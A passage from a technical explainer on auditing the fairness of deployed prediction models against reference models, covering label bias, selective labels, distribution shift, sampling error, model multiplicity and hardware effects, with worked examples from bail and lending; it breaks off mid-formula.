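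In a hypothetical audit, groups A and B each contain 1,000 released defendants, and 300 in each group commit a new crime. The police arrest all 300 in group A. In group B they arrest only 150, because the other 150 live in a district that they rarely patrol. The deployed model uses home addresses and past arrests, and flags exactly the people whom the police later arrest. The reference model flags everyone who commits a new crime.

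| | Deployed model | Reference model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People flagged in group A | 300 | 300 |
| People flagged in group B | 150 | 300 |
| False positive rate in group A, judged by arrests | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate in group B, judged by arrests | 0% | 18% |
| False negative rate in group A, judged by crimes | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate in group B, judged by crimes | 50% | 0% |

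The reference makes no errors in identifying who committed a crime, while the deployed model misses half of the offenders in group B and none in group A. But when both are compared with arrests, the deployed model appears to make no errors, and the reference appears to flag 150 innocent people, all in group B. An auditor who trusted the arrest records would therefore blame the reference for the 18-point difference in disparity.

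Nothing in the arrest file would reveal the mistake. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", because a difference between groups could be real or come from the labels. It recommends consulting experts in the field, and sometimes running a dedicated experiment or checking the label against another measure of the same thing.

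An auditor can still calculate how large the label errors would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* develops this sensitivity analysis for several fairness metrics and applies it to COMPAS and to a tool built on sentencing data from Pennsylvania.

In the Broward County file, after Barenstein's correction, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants with a higher-risk score were rearrested. There were 349 white defendants with a higher-risk score but no new arrest. By a rough calculation, if about 40 of them had committed a crime without being caught, and no Black defendants had, the two percentages would be equal. If many more had, a higher-risk label would be correct more often for white defendants than for Black defendants, which would undermine Northpointe's defence of the tool. ProPublica's finding is less sensitive to uncaught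 crime. Reclassifying those 40 people would lower the white false positive rate from 23% to 21%, slightly widening the gap ProPublica reported between white and Black defendants' false positive rates.

Some researchers use convictions instead of arrests. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) does so because a conviction requires much stronger evidence, so the people it counts as reoffending almost certainly did. This guards against wrongful arrests, but it still misses the 150 people in the rarely patrolled district, who were never arrested and so never convicted. The study acknowledges that convictions leave out undetected crimes.

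### Outcomes that exist only for some people

When a judge refuses bail, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses this example to explain selective labels, where a human decision determines whether there is an outcome to record. Lending has the same problem, so Tan and colleagues could compare Lending Club's grades with repayment only for loans that were made.

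People who were refused might have behaved differently from accepted people with the same recorded features, because decision-makers often know things that aren't in the file. Suppose 200 defendants have a previous felony conviction, and judges release the 100 who make the better impression at the hearing. If 20 of those reoffend, the recorded rate for people with a previous felony is 20%. If 60 of the other 100 would have reoffended, the true rate is 40%, and a reference model fitted to the file would greatly underestimate the risk for this group.

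The error can also differ by group. If judges release Black defendants only when they seem especially safe, the recorded outcomes of those released will make Black defendants as a whole look safer than they are. A reference model fitted to those outcomes would give Black defendants risk scores that are too low, and a deployed model with correct scores would appear biased against them.

A decision can also change the outcome a model is trained to predict. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that was trained to predict complications from pneumonia and recommended sending patients with asthma home. These patients were at high risk, but the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of patients who had needed further care. A reference model trained on the same records would have made the same recommendation.

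In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty in this setting as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it might replace. The commentary discusses work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who examined evaluators' current rules of thumb, improved on them, and tested their own methods in a real criminal justice setting.

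### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Courts often assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges release many more people than others. An auditor can use the lenient judges' cases to learn about people whom a stricter judge would have detained.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend or miss a court date. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 do. The auditor has the model pick 100 of the lenient judge's 900 to detain, leaving 800. The auditor knows the outcome for all 800, because the lenient judge released them. If only 110 of them reoffended or missed a court date, the model made better choices than the strict judge at the same release rate. The auditor could give the deployed model and a reference model the same task and compare their errors in each racial group. This works only for models that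 detain more people than the lenient judge did, because the outcome is still missing for anyone whom the lenient judge detained and the model would release.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used the near-random assignment of judges to compare an algorithm with judges' bail decisions. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) says the 2018 study showed that algorithms could be more accurate than the judges and also reduce racial disparities.

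*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) extended the comparison to people whom no judge released. A judge who released nearly everyone would have almost no missing outcomes in her cases. No such judge exists, but the auditor can plot each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, and extend the trend to a release rate of 100%. If misconduct is 20% among people released by judges who release 60% of defendants, and 25% for judges who release 80%, a straight line gives 30% for all defendants. The three economists had already used this approach to study judges' own decisions in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, although that paper was not published until 2022.

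They applied it to 595,186 cases heard by 268 New York City judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. They studied their own algorithm, a set of decision trees trained on released defendants without using race. They set its threshold so that it recommended releasing 73% of defendants, the same share the judges had released.

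The extrapolation estimated the misconduct rate at 34.6% for all white defendants and 43.6% for all Black defendants. Among defendants whom judges had released, the rates were 27% and 34%, so an auditor who used those figures as base rates would have substantially underestimated misconduct in both groups.

A second extrapolation estimated how many defendants the algorithm would release who would then commit misconduct. They made up 22.6% of all white defendants and 21.3% of all Black defendants. Dividing by the misconduct rates gives the algorithm's false negative rate for each group:

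white defendants: 0.226 / 0.346 ≈ 65%

Black defendants: 0.213 / 0.436 ≈ 49%

The algorithm would therefore release about two thirds of the white defendants who would commit misconduct, but only half of the Black defendants who would. Among defendants who would not, the gap also favoured white defendants but was too small to distinguish from chance. Arnold and colleagues averaged the two gaps, weighting each by the share of defendants it applied to, and got 7.9 percentage points, about three quarters of the raw 10.4-point difference in recommended release rates. A simpler regression-based model had a gap of 6.7 points.

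An auditor who looked only at the released defendants, without correcting for selective labels, would have estimated a disparity 1.2 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Selective labels had little effect on the measured disparity in this setting.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold and colleagues fitted a linear risk score to data on released defendants. The score was 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Refitting it with corrected estimates for the whole population reduced its average squared error by about 12.5% but barely changed the racial gap. To remove the gap, they adjusted each input, such as previous felony convictions, so that it no longer differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted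 model was almost as accurate as the refitted one.

These results rest on three assumptions. First, judges must receive comparable cases, which the researchers checked within each court and time period. Second, judges must affect misconduct only through the decision to release, not by, for instance, frightening defendants into turning up for trial. Third, the trend must continue beyond the most lenient judges. Some judges released 85% of defendants or more, so the trend had to be extended only a fairly short way. If the most lenient judges had released only half of defendants, the results would depend much more on the shape assumed for the trend.

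The missing labels the method recovers also measure the same outcome as the recorded ones. If the New York police arrested Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, the 43.6% is too high, and so is the estimate of how many Black defendants the algorithm rightly detains. Arnold and colleagues report similar results for their adjusted model when they used only missed court dates, which don't depend on police patrols in the same way.

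A lender that applies one model to every applicant has no lenient and strict officers to compare. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a change in policy or prices could serve instead, if its timing was effectively random.

### Random samples and bounds

The most direct remedy is to decide some cases at random. Arnold and colleagues describe an ideal experiment in which researchers randomly assign some people to an intervention that reveals the outcome. The averages for those people then estimate the averages for everyone, so researchers don't need to extrapolate from a trend.

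The hypothetical lender refused 500 members of group A and 300 of group B. Suppose it now lends to 100 of the refused applicants in each group, chosen by lottery, and 40 in each group repay. At that rate, an estimated 200 applicants in group A and 120 in group B were wrongly refused. The estimated gap in false positive rates is 23 points, plus or minus about seven. The lottery is expensive for the lender, because 120 of the 200 loans went bad. In bail, a lottery would lead to crimes by people whom a judge would have detained, which is one reason to look for natural variation between judges first.

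Random selection is easier to justify when the decision is only whether to investigate. An office that pays benefits finds fraud only in the files it opens. Suppose 5% of claims are fraudulent in each of two groups of 10,000 people, and the office's model sends inspectors to 2,000 files in group A and 500 in group B. If the model is no better than chance within each group, the inspectors will find about 100 frauds in group A and 25 in group B. A reference model trained with unopened files labelled as honest would predict four times as much fraud in group A, and would agree with the deployed model. Inspecting 1,000 random files from each group would find about 50 frauds in each and expose the error. The inspectors should not know the scores, since they might search harder where they expect to find fraud. Even then, random selection can't correct a definition of fraud that includes honest mistakes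 on a form.

An auditor who can't run a lottery can calculate bounds, the most and least favourable values that the missing outcomes allow. In the lender's case, anywhere from none to all of the refused applicants might have repaid. Group A's false positive rate could be anything from 0% to 62.5%, and group B's anything from 0% to 34%. The gap, A's rate minus B's, is therefore between minus 34 and plus 62.5 percentage points, a range too wide to show even which group has the higher rate.

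Assumptions narrow the range. If the auditor could justify assuming that between 30% and 60% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid, the gap would be between 10 and 37 points, so group A would be worse off in every case. Other methods assume a limit on how far refused people differ from accepted people with the same recorded features, and their conclusions are only as credible as that limit. Arnold and colleagues cite work by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2023) as an example of this approach.

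Comparing the deployed model with a reference narrows the range without any assumption about who would have repaid. The lender accepted the 160 people whom only the newer model would refuse, so it knows that all of them defaulted. It doesn't know the outcomes of the 160 people whom only the deployed model refused, or of the people whom both refused. The people whom both refused affect the difference in disparity only through the number of repayers in each group. In the worst cases, the difference lies between minus 9 and plus 25 points. That range is about a third as wide as the one for the deployed model's gap, but it still includes zero, so the auditor would need a lottery or a defensible assumption to show that the deployed model treats group A worse.

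## Differences that come from the new data or from chance

Most models make fewer mistakes on cases they were trained on, so an auditor tests both models on cases that neither was trained on. If those cases come from this year's applicants, the test also shows how the deployed model treats the people it currently affects.

New cases can also create a difference in disparity or hide one, for any of several reasons. This year's borrowers have not had time to default, and the lender may not have recorded which group they belong to. The population may have changed since the lender built its model, and any sample varies by chance.

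### How a disparity appears in an unchanged model

Distribution shift takes several forms, which affect fairness metrics differently:

- The mix of applicants may change. If the lender's model has always been worse at judging young people, and group A's applicants are younger than they used to be, the group's error rates will rise.
- The relation between features and outcomes may change. Temporary work may once have been a sign of likely default, while today's temporary workers repay as reliably as anyone else. A model fitted to the old records still marks them down.
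- Base rates may change. After a factory closes, more members of group A may default, although the defaulters look the same on paper as earlier ones, and so do the repayers.

A change in base rates is the simplest case. Suppose another lender's model refuses 60% of applicants who would default and 20% of those who would repay, in both groups. Last year, 30% of applicants in each group would have defaulted. This year, 50% of those in group A would.

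| | Group A, last year | Group A, this year | Group B, both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Refusal rate | 32% | 40% | 32% |
| Positive predictive value | 56% | 75% | 56% |

The model has not changed and still satisfies equalized odds, but the refusal rates now differ by 8 points and the predictive values by 19. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* that equalized odds continues to hold when default rates change, as long as the defaulters and the repayers in each group each keep the same mix of features. They also proved that a model with any predictive power can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the changes in the two groups happen to offset each other.

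Adding a reference doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the reference is more accurate than the deployed model and refuses 80% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in both groups. It refused 31% of each group last year, and this year it refuses 45% of group A and 31% of group B. The disparity in refusal rates is now 8 points for the deployed model and 14 for the reference, so the difference in disparity has gone from zero to minus 6 points, and the deployed model appears to favour group A. This happens only because a more accurate model's refusals follow the base rate more closely. The difference in disparity is still zero when measured by false positive rates.

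Real shifts in data often combine several kinds of change. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to recognise skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from a service in two US states. The largest gap in the model's accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on further cases from the same service and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

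They compared the two sets of cases one step at a time to find out what had changed. The Colombian patients were older. After they reweighted the cases to match age and sex, some conditions were still more common in one set than in the other. After they matched the conditions too, the photographs still differed. Because demographics, conditions and photographs had all shifted, fairness measured on one set could not be relied on to hold on the other, whichever metric was used.

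A second model, which predicted long stays in intensive care, had a gap of about 7 points between age groups in both general units and specialised heart units. But patients aged 45 to 64 were among those it served worse in the general units and among those it served better in the heart units.

Economic conditions can have similar effects on credit scores. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the racial gap in true positive rates ranged from about 1 to 8 points across test years. The gap fluctuated most in 2020 and 2021, when the data simulated a recession.

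The result also depends on which population the audit cases represent. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compared regularly updated models with their original versions on census employment data from 29 states. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points. When each record was weighted by the number of people it represented, updating widened the gap by 0.5 points. The false positive rate for Black people rose in both calculations, so they did not benefit even when the gap narrowed.

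### When the reference is only newer

The auditor's reference for the original lender was fitted to more recent repayment records than the deployed model was. Some of the 11-point difference in disparity may therefore come from the age of the deployed model's records. If temporary workers now repay reliably and most of them belong to group A, any model fitted to the old records would wrongly refuse more of group A than the reference does, however carefully the lender built it.

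The auditor can separate the two effects by fitting a third model with the reference's method on the deployed model's old records, then running it on this year's applicants. The deployed model's gap in false positive rates is 23 points and the reference's is 11. If the third model's gap is 20.5 points, about 9.5 points of the 12-point difference come from the age of the records and about 2.5 from the lender's choice of model.

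Even when the model's age is the cause, members of group A who would repay are still being denied loans, and a lender that never updates its model is responsible for that. But the remedy is to refit the model, and it would be wrong to accuse the lender of designing it badly.

Newer records can also be unrepresentative of later years. If the reference model was fitted to data from a year in which one industry collapsed, it may predict defaults that will not recur, and the older model may predict next year's defaults more accurately.

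### Audit data without outcomes

An auditor who can't wait for outcomes may use the reference model's decisions as labels, assuming that everyone it accepts would repay and everyone it refuses would not. For the original lender, this would give the deployed model false positive rates of 20% in group A and 9% in group B, when the true rates are 40% and 17%. The gap shrinks by about half because both models refuse 100 people in group A and 60 in group B who would have repaid, and these count as correct refusals.

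A majority vote among several classifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each wrong for about 20% of applicants, independently of one another, the majority is wrong for about 10%. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong for 20%. A vote could therefore label group B more accurately than group A, even if each classifier is equally accurate for both, if the classifiers share more of their mistakes on group A.

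*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a decision-maker, similar to a lender, that fills in missing outcomes with predictions. It warns that these predictions can amplify biases in the available training data.

A small sample of real outcomes can correct the stand-in labels, but the auditor has to make the correction separately for each group. Suppose a hospital's model flags X-rays as showing disease, and the reference model labels 30% of the flagged X-rays in each group as healthy. Doctors check a random sample and find the true share is 40% in group A and 20% in group B. If the groups are equally large and the auditor pools them, the errors cancel and the labels look right on average, so the auditor would report no gap in false alarms when the real gap is 20 percentage points.

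Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a method that corrects each group separately:

1. Obtain true outcomes for a small random sample.
2. Within each group, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the audited model's score, its decision and any other useful information.
3. Use that model to estimate the outcomes of all the unlabelled cases, and calculate the fairness metric from the estimates.

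Including the audited model's score and decision in step 2 protects against a poor choice of prediction model. In each group's labelled sample, the fitting procedure makes the predicted number of positive outcomes match the real number, both overall and among the cases that the audited model flagged. Errors in individual predictions then tend to cancel out in the metric.

In two medical audits, the method reduced the variance of the estimates by about half compared with using the labelled cases alone, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of labelled cases. Gao and Gronsbell warn that an earlier method relied on stronger assumptions and could give precise but wrong answers when those assumptions failed. Their own method needs the labelled cases to be a random sample, so a lender that has outcomes only for the people it accepted can't use it.

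If only base rates have changed, an auditor can estimate them without any new outcomes. Rearranging the earlier formula for a group's refusal rate gives its base rate:

p = (refusal rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

In the example with the changed base rate, group A's refusal rate this year is 40%. With the old error rates, the formula gives a base rate of (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20), or 50%, which is correct. But the refusal rate would also be about 40% if the base rate had stayed at 30% and the false positive rate had risen from 20% to 31%, so refusal rates alone are not enough to tell which change occurred. In the second case, the model would be treating repayers in group A worse than before, but the formula would still give a base rate of about 50%, wrongly indicating a rise in defaults.

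### Audit data without group membership

Lenders may not record applicants' ethnicity, so auditors sometimes infer it from names or addresses. The effect of mistakes is simple if they have nothing to do with the lender's decisions. Let u be the share of people labelled A who really belong to group A, and v the share of people labelled B who really belong to group B. Then

measured gap = (u + v − 1) × true gap

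If both shares are 80%, the original lender's 20-point gap in refusal rates shrinks to 12 points. If the mistakes are unrelated to either model's decisions, the difference in disparity shrinks by the same factor, so it keeps its sign.

When an auditor infers group membership from addresses, though, the mistakes are often related to the lender's decisions. Suppose half of group A live in districts where nearly everyone belongs to the group, and the lender refuses 60% of them. The other half live in mixed districts, and the lender refuses 40% of them. If the auditor labels only people in the first set of districts as A, the refusal rates are 60% for people labelled A and 33% for everyone else. This gap of 27 points is larger than the true one. Names cause similar problems, because a surname may identify some members of a group much more reliably than others.

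Auditors can avoid guessing about individuals by combining separate sets of data. The lender's file might give the number of refusals in each postcode, while the census gives the size of each group there. If 60 of 100 applicants in a postcode belong to group A and the lender refused 50 of the 100, then between 10 and 50 of those refused belong to group A, so the group's refusal rate is between 17% and 83%. If 95 of the 100 belong to group A instead, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%.

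*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) uses this approach with separate datasets that share some variables, and considers every combination of group and outcome that the datasets allow. In the paper's tests, the average of the fairness metric over those combinations was close to the true value, but the tests involved few variables and only one type of metric. There is also no particular reason to expect the average to be right, so an auditor should report the whole range of values.

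### How much chance can explain

With outcomes and group membership known, the standard error gives the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that comes from sampling alone. For the difference in disparity, Δ, it depends on how many people the two models disagree about. As before, d is the share of a group's repayers whom only the deployed model refuses, and r is the share whom only the reference refuses. With n repayers in each group,

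v = d + r − (d − r)²

standard error of Δ = √(v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B)

For the original lender, v is 0.16 in group A, which has 500 repayers, and 0.078 in group B, which has 700. The standard error is 2.1 points, so a 95% interval around Δ runs from 7.4 to 15.5 points. If group A had only 40 repayers and all the rates were the same, group A's part of the result would come from eight people, the standard error would be 6.4 points, and the interval would run from minus 1 to 24 points.

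An audit with a group that small has a good chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 18 points or more. Ferrara calls the range below such a limit a "no-power zone" and proposes using Bayesian methods instead of standard tests when groups are small.

Running both models on the same people usually makes the estimate of Δ more precise. With separate samples of the same size, the lender's standard error would be 3.3 points instead of 2.1. But the standard error grows as the models disagree more often, and if they never wrongly refused the same member of group A, it would be 3.5 points even with shared cases.

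Using signed gaps, as Chouldechova and G'Sell do, also keeps chance from inflating the average gap. If a model's true gap is zero, chance will still produce small gaps in both directions. These average out to zero if the auditor keeps their signs, but not if the auditor measures only their size.

Ceross and Zhu give an example in which an original model treats both groups alike and an updated one has a 5-point gap. With 500 relevant cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original model appears, by chance, to have a gap of 2 points on average. Subtracting the size of the original model's gap from the size of the updated model's gives an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. In 2,000 simulated audits over ten periods, a common type of 95% interval included the true value only 12% of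 the time.

The same inflation affects summaries of many groups. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance. If every group has 50 members and a true error rate of 20%, the measured rates will typically differ from 20% by nearly 6 percentage points. Subtracting the sampling variance corrects the estimate. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, adds the same kind of noise again and needs a second correction. On census income data, disparities that had looked statistically significant no longer did after both corrections.

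How an auditor calculates an interval can matter as much as the data. Ceross and Zhu applied two standard methods to the same 2,000 simulated audits to decide whether updating had changed a disparity by more than half a point. Most results were inconclusive with either method. One method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, while the other gave 376 correct and 43 wrong.

### Testing again and again

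Companies often monitor models continuously, and repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tests Δ every month on new applicants, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Retesting as data accumulate and stopping at the first significant result also raises the chance of a false alarm.

Sequential tests allow repeated checks. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, the auditor adds one case at a time and compares how well the data so far fit a violation (a gap above the permitted limit) and compliance (a gap within it). The auditor declares a violation once the data fit a violation 16 times better than compliance, and declares compliance once they fit compliance nearly five times better than a violation. If neither happens within 4,000 cases or before the cases run out, the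 result is inconclusive.

With a limit of 5 points on the gap, the sequential test needed an average of 191 cases to detect a 17-point gap in positive predictions and 2,349 to detect a 9-point gap. A quarter of the runs for the 9-point gap were inconclusive. For a 7.5-point gap in true positive rates, 80% of the runs were inconclusive, while a single test on all 3,362 available cases gave the right answer every time. The sequential test saves the most cases when the gap is far from the limit. Its stopping points come from a simpler kind of test, so they don't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms.

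### Equally accurate models that disagree

Larger samples of applicants don't remove the chance involved in training. Two models can have the same accuracy but decide individual cases differently because one started from different random numbers or was trained on slightly different cases, which is called model multiplicity. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) separates model multiplicity from sampling error by measuring fairness on repeated samples of 1,000 cases, both with a new model fitted to each sample and with a single fixed model.

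An auditor can use the same idea to measure how much disagreement is normal. The original lender's deployed model and the reference disagree on 20% of group A and 12% of group B. Suppose the auditor trains the reference again, changing only the random numbers. If the two references disagree on 5% of each group, chance in training explains little of the disagreement with the deployed model. If they disagree on 18% of group A and 11% of group B, chance could explain nearly all of that disagreement.

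The auditor should then calculate Δ with each of, say, 20 retrained references. Values from 9 to 13 points would support the original finding, while values from minus 3 to 20 would mean that the result depended on which reference the auditor happened to train.

Chance in training doesn't excuse a gap in the way that sampling error might, because the lender uses one particular model. If randomness in that model's training happened to disadvantage group A, people in the group are still denied loans as a result. The case for replacing the model would be stronger if equally accurate retrained versions had smaller gaps.

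In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) used multiplicity to cast doubt on much of the existing research on fairness. They trained 101 models for each task on resampled versions of the same training data. For each person in the test data, they calculated self-consistency, the chance that two of the models would agree. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly.

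On the COMPAS data, with models built from many random decision trees, self-consistency was below 0.7 for about half of the people. At 0.7, roughly 83 models give one answer and 18 the other. For nearly a quarter of the people it was about 0.5, so their prediction depended almost entirely on which model somebody happened to pick. These arbitrary predictions were about equally common across racial groups. On an older census income dataset, they were more common for men than for women.

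Cooper and colleagues then combined the models and let the combination abstain when too few of them agreed. Its predictions were close to fair by the usual metrics on most of the standard datasets, even without a method designed to improve fairness. With a simpler type of model on the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 points. Their explanation is that earlier studies often measured only a few models, whose gaps varied widely by chance.

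The combined models' error rates leave out the people on whom they abstained, who are harder to predict. On the census data, the error rate would have been close to 40% for those people, compared with 8% for the rest. The study doesn't contradict ProPublica's findings, because ProPublica measured the scores that COMPAS itself had produced, while Cooper and colleagues trained their own models on data about the same defendants. The model that a court uses could have a large gap even if the average gap across many possible models is small.

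### The same model on different hardware

Even a fixed model can give different answers on different computers. Computers round numbers during calculations, and the rounding depends on the chip, the software and the number of digits they keep. A tiny difference in rounding can move a score from just below the threshold to just above it.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether this affects fairness audits. They kept the model, records, threshold and audit code the same and changed only how computers ran the model. They tested three types of conventional model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, on predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission.

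Some of the changes affected only the arithmetic. Others were settings that companies use to save time and money, and these can also round the model's stored parameters or replace the software that runs it. The table shows how many of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions changed compared with a high-precision calculation.

| Setting | Decisions changed |
| --- | --- |
| Strict 32-bit arithmetic, on three chips | 0 |
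| Faster arithmetic with more rounding, on two Nvidia chips | 41 and 39 |
| 16-bit serving software | 448 |
| 8-bit serving software | 3,654 |

The two Nvidia chips changed only 22 of the same decisions. The 8-bit setting changed 1.8% of all decisions, and 4.1% of those about hospital readmission.

In the tests that Zhang and Chu had planned, changes to the arithmetic alone did not alter any audit verdict. But for the smaller language model and two of the conventional types, the cost-saving settings changed 6 of 60 verdicts on whether a gap was within 5 points. All six were among the 17 cases where sampling error had already made the answer uncertain. None of the settings changed a verdict under the four-fifths rule.

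The clearest case was an audit of the larger language model's employment predictions for men and women. The gap in positive predictions was 5.7 points with strict 32-bit arithmetic, so the model failed the audit, but 4.2 points with 8-bit serving software, so it passed. The share of people with a positive prediction also rose, from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold to select the same number of people as before, the gap was 5.4 points and the model failed again. They conclude that the verdict depended on the setting, and they do not claim that the 8-bit software was fairer.

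Retraining had a larger effect than changing the arithmetic. When Zhang and Chu retrained a small neural network with new random numbers, between 3.4% and 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task. Six of its 60 verdicts also changed, though none of those six concerned the 5-point limit. Changing only the arithmetic altered at most 31 of the original network's decisions on any task. An auditor with limited time should therefore retrain the reference model before checking the effect of different chips, but should still record the arithmetic settings, since a company could otherwise choose whichever settings produce a pass.

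### Checks before calling a difference bias

A careful auditor would fix the metric, the limit and the number of tests in advance, and then:

1. Confirm that the cases are outside both models' training data and represent the people the claim is about.
2. Compare the mix of applicants, the base rates and the error rates with those from the time of the deployed model's training.
3. Refit the reference's method to the deployed model's old records, to measure the effect of age.
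4. Check any estimated outcomes or group labels against a random sample from each group, and calculate how large their errors would have to be to remove the difference.
5. Report Δ with its sign and interval, the number of disagreements behind it, and the smallest difference the audit could have detected.
6. Retrain the reference several times and see whether Δ keeps its sign and approximate size.
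7. Run the deployed model with the numerical settings that the company uses in practice, and repeat the run with strict 32-bit arithmetic.
8. Repeat the comparison on a later batch of applicants, without changing either model.

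## Whether the bias lies in the data or in the model

An auditor who has ruled out chance and changes in the population still has to work out what would close the gap. If the lender's records are at fault, it needs better records, and if its algorithm is at fault, it needs a different algorithm. But "data" and "model" each cover several things. A fault in the data may lie in:

- the sampling, if the records include too few members of group A
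- the features, if they leave out whatever distinguishes group A's repayers from its defaulters
- the labels, if they record the wrong outcome, or record it less accurately for one group
- the world itself, if the records are accurate but describe people whom past discrimination made poorer

On the model's side, the lender chooses a learning algorithm, an objective to optimise, a capacity (how complicated a pattern the model can represent) and a threshold for refusing people. Some choices involve both the data and the model. In the health-care case, medical costs were a column in the data, but somebody chose that column as the target.

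Whether the bias lies in the data or in the model is a precise question only when it concerns a particular change. For example, we can ask how much the disparity would shrink if the lender replaced either its records or its algorithm and kept the other. Answering this requires specifying the replacement.

### Two algorithms and two sets of records

This requires four numbers, and the original lender's audit has already produced three of them. The fourth is the gap for the lender's method fitted to new records. Suppose it is 13.5 points.

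| Gap in false positive rates | Old records | New records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lender's method | 23 | 13.5 |
| Auditor's method | 20.5 | 11 |

Using new records reduces the gap by 9.5 points, and using the auditor's method reduces it by 2.5 points. Each reduction is the same size with or without the other, so together they total 12 points, and the auditor can attribute 9.5 of those to the data.

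Now suppose the fourth number is 21. The shares then depend on which change comes first.

| Order of change | Credited to the records | Credited to the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records first (23 → 21 → 11) | 2 | 10 |
| Method first (23 → 20.5 → 11) | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Average of the two | 5.75 | 6.25 |

This could happen if temporary workers now repay reliably, but only after a year with the same agency. The lender's method gives all temporary workers the same penalty, so newer records barely help it. The auditor's method could treat the two kinds of temporary worker differently, but the old records contain no such difference. Either change alone removes 2 or 2.5 points, and another 7.5 points disappear only if the lender makes both. The average is a reasonable way to divide the gap between the data and the model, but it doesn't predict what either change would achieve by itself. With only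 three of the four numbers, the auditor can't tell which case applies.

In *Who's responsible?*, Yona, Ghorbani and Zou (2021) constructed an extreme example in which a fifth of the training examples have the wrong label. A simple algorithm, which can only draw a straight line between the two classes, can't fit the wrong labels and so makes no errors on correctly labelled test cases. A more flexible algorithm does fit them, and gets a fifth of the test cases wrong. Either correcting the labels or switching to the simple algorithm would remove all the errors.

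### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divided a gap in errors by cause, without choosing a second dataset. They considered what would happen if someone trained the same algorithm on many random samples from one population. Each group's error then has three parts:

- Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the recorded features. If half of the people who fill in a form identically go on to default, no model can do better than a coin toss on them.
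- Bias, in the statistician's sense, arises when the algorithm's typical prediction across all those samples differs from the best possible one.
- Variance comes from the accidents of one particular training sample.

The gap between the groups is the sum of three differences:

gap = (noise_A − noise_B) + (bias_A − bias_B) + (variance_A − variance_B)

| Part that differs | Likely cause | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
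| Noise | The features predict the outcome better in one group | Record more features |
| Bias | The algorithm can't represent one group's pattern | Use a different or more flexible type of model |
| Variance | The sample has few cases from one group | Collect more cases, especially from that group |

Chen and colleagues also proved that if the noise differs between the groups, a model can have equal errors in both only if it gets more features or makes worse predictions than the existing features allow. Many fairness methods equalize errors by making predictions worse, which Chen and colleagues consider hard to justify in medicine.

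Their experiments give an example of each kind of data problem. They predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18% were about books by women. The average squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Adding reviews of women's books to the training data brought the error for those books below the error for men's, so the gap came mainly from the shortage of examples. For cancer patients in intensive care, the error in predicting death ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and training on more patients seemed unlikely to help. Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories instead.

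A third experiment, on census income data, shows how hard the parts are to measure. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women by 40%. Extrapolating to unlimited data left a gap of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. The false positive gap was no smaller than the one already observed, so more data of the same kind would not close it. Noise is a plausible reason, since all three methods of estimating it gave higher upper limits for men than for women. But the methods disagreed about the amount of noise, with upper limits for men of 4%, 19% and 29%.

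An auditor with a reference model might hope to avoid estimating the noise. Chen and colleagues wrote that noise cancels when one compares two models' gaps, because it doesn't depend on the model. This is true for squared error. If an applicant's chance of default is p and a model gives a score of q, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

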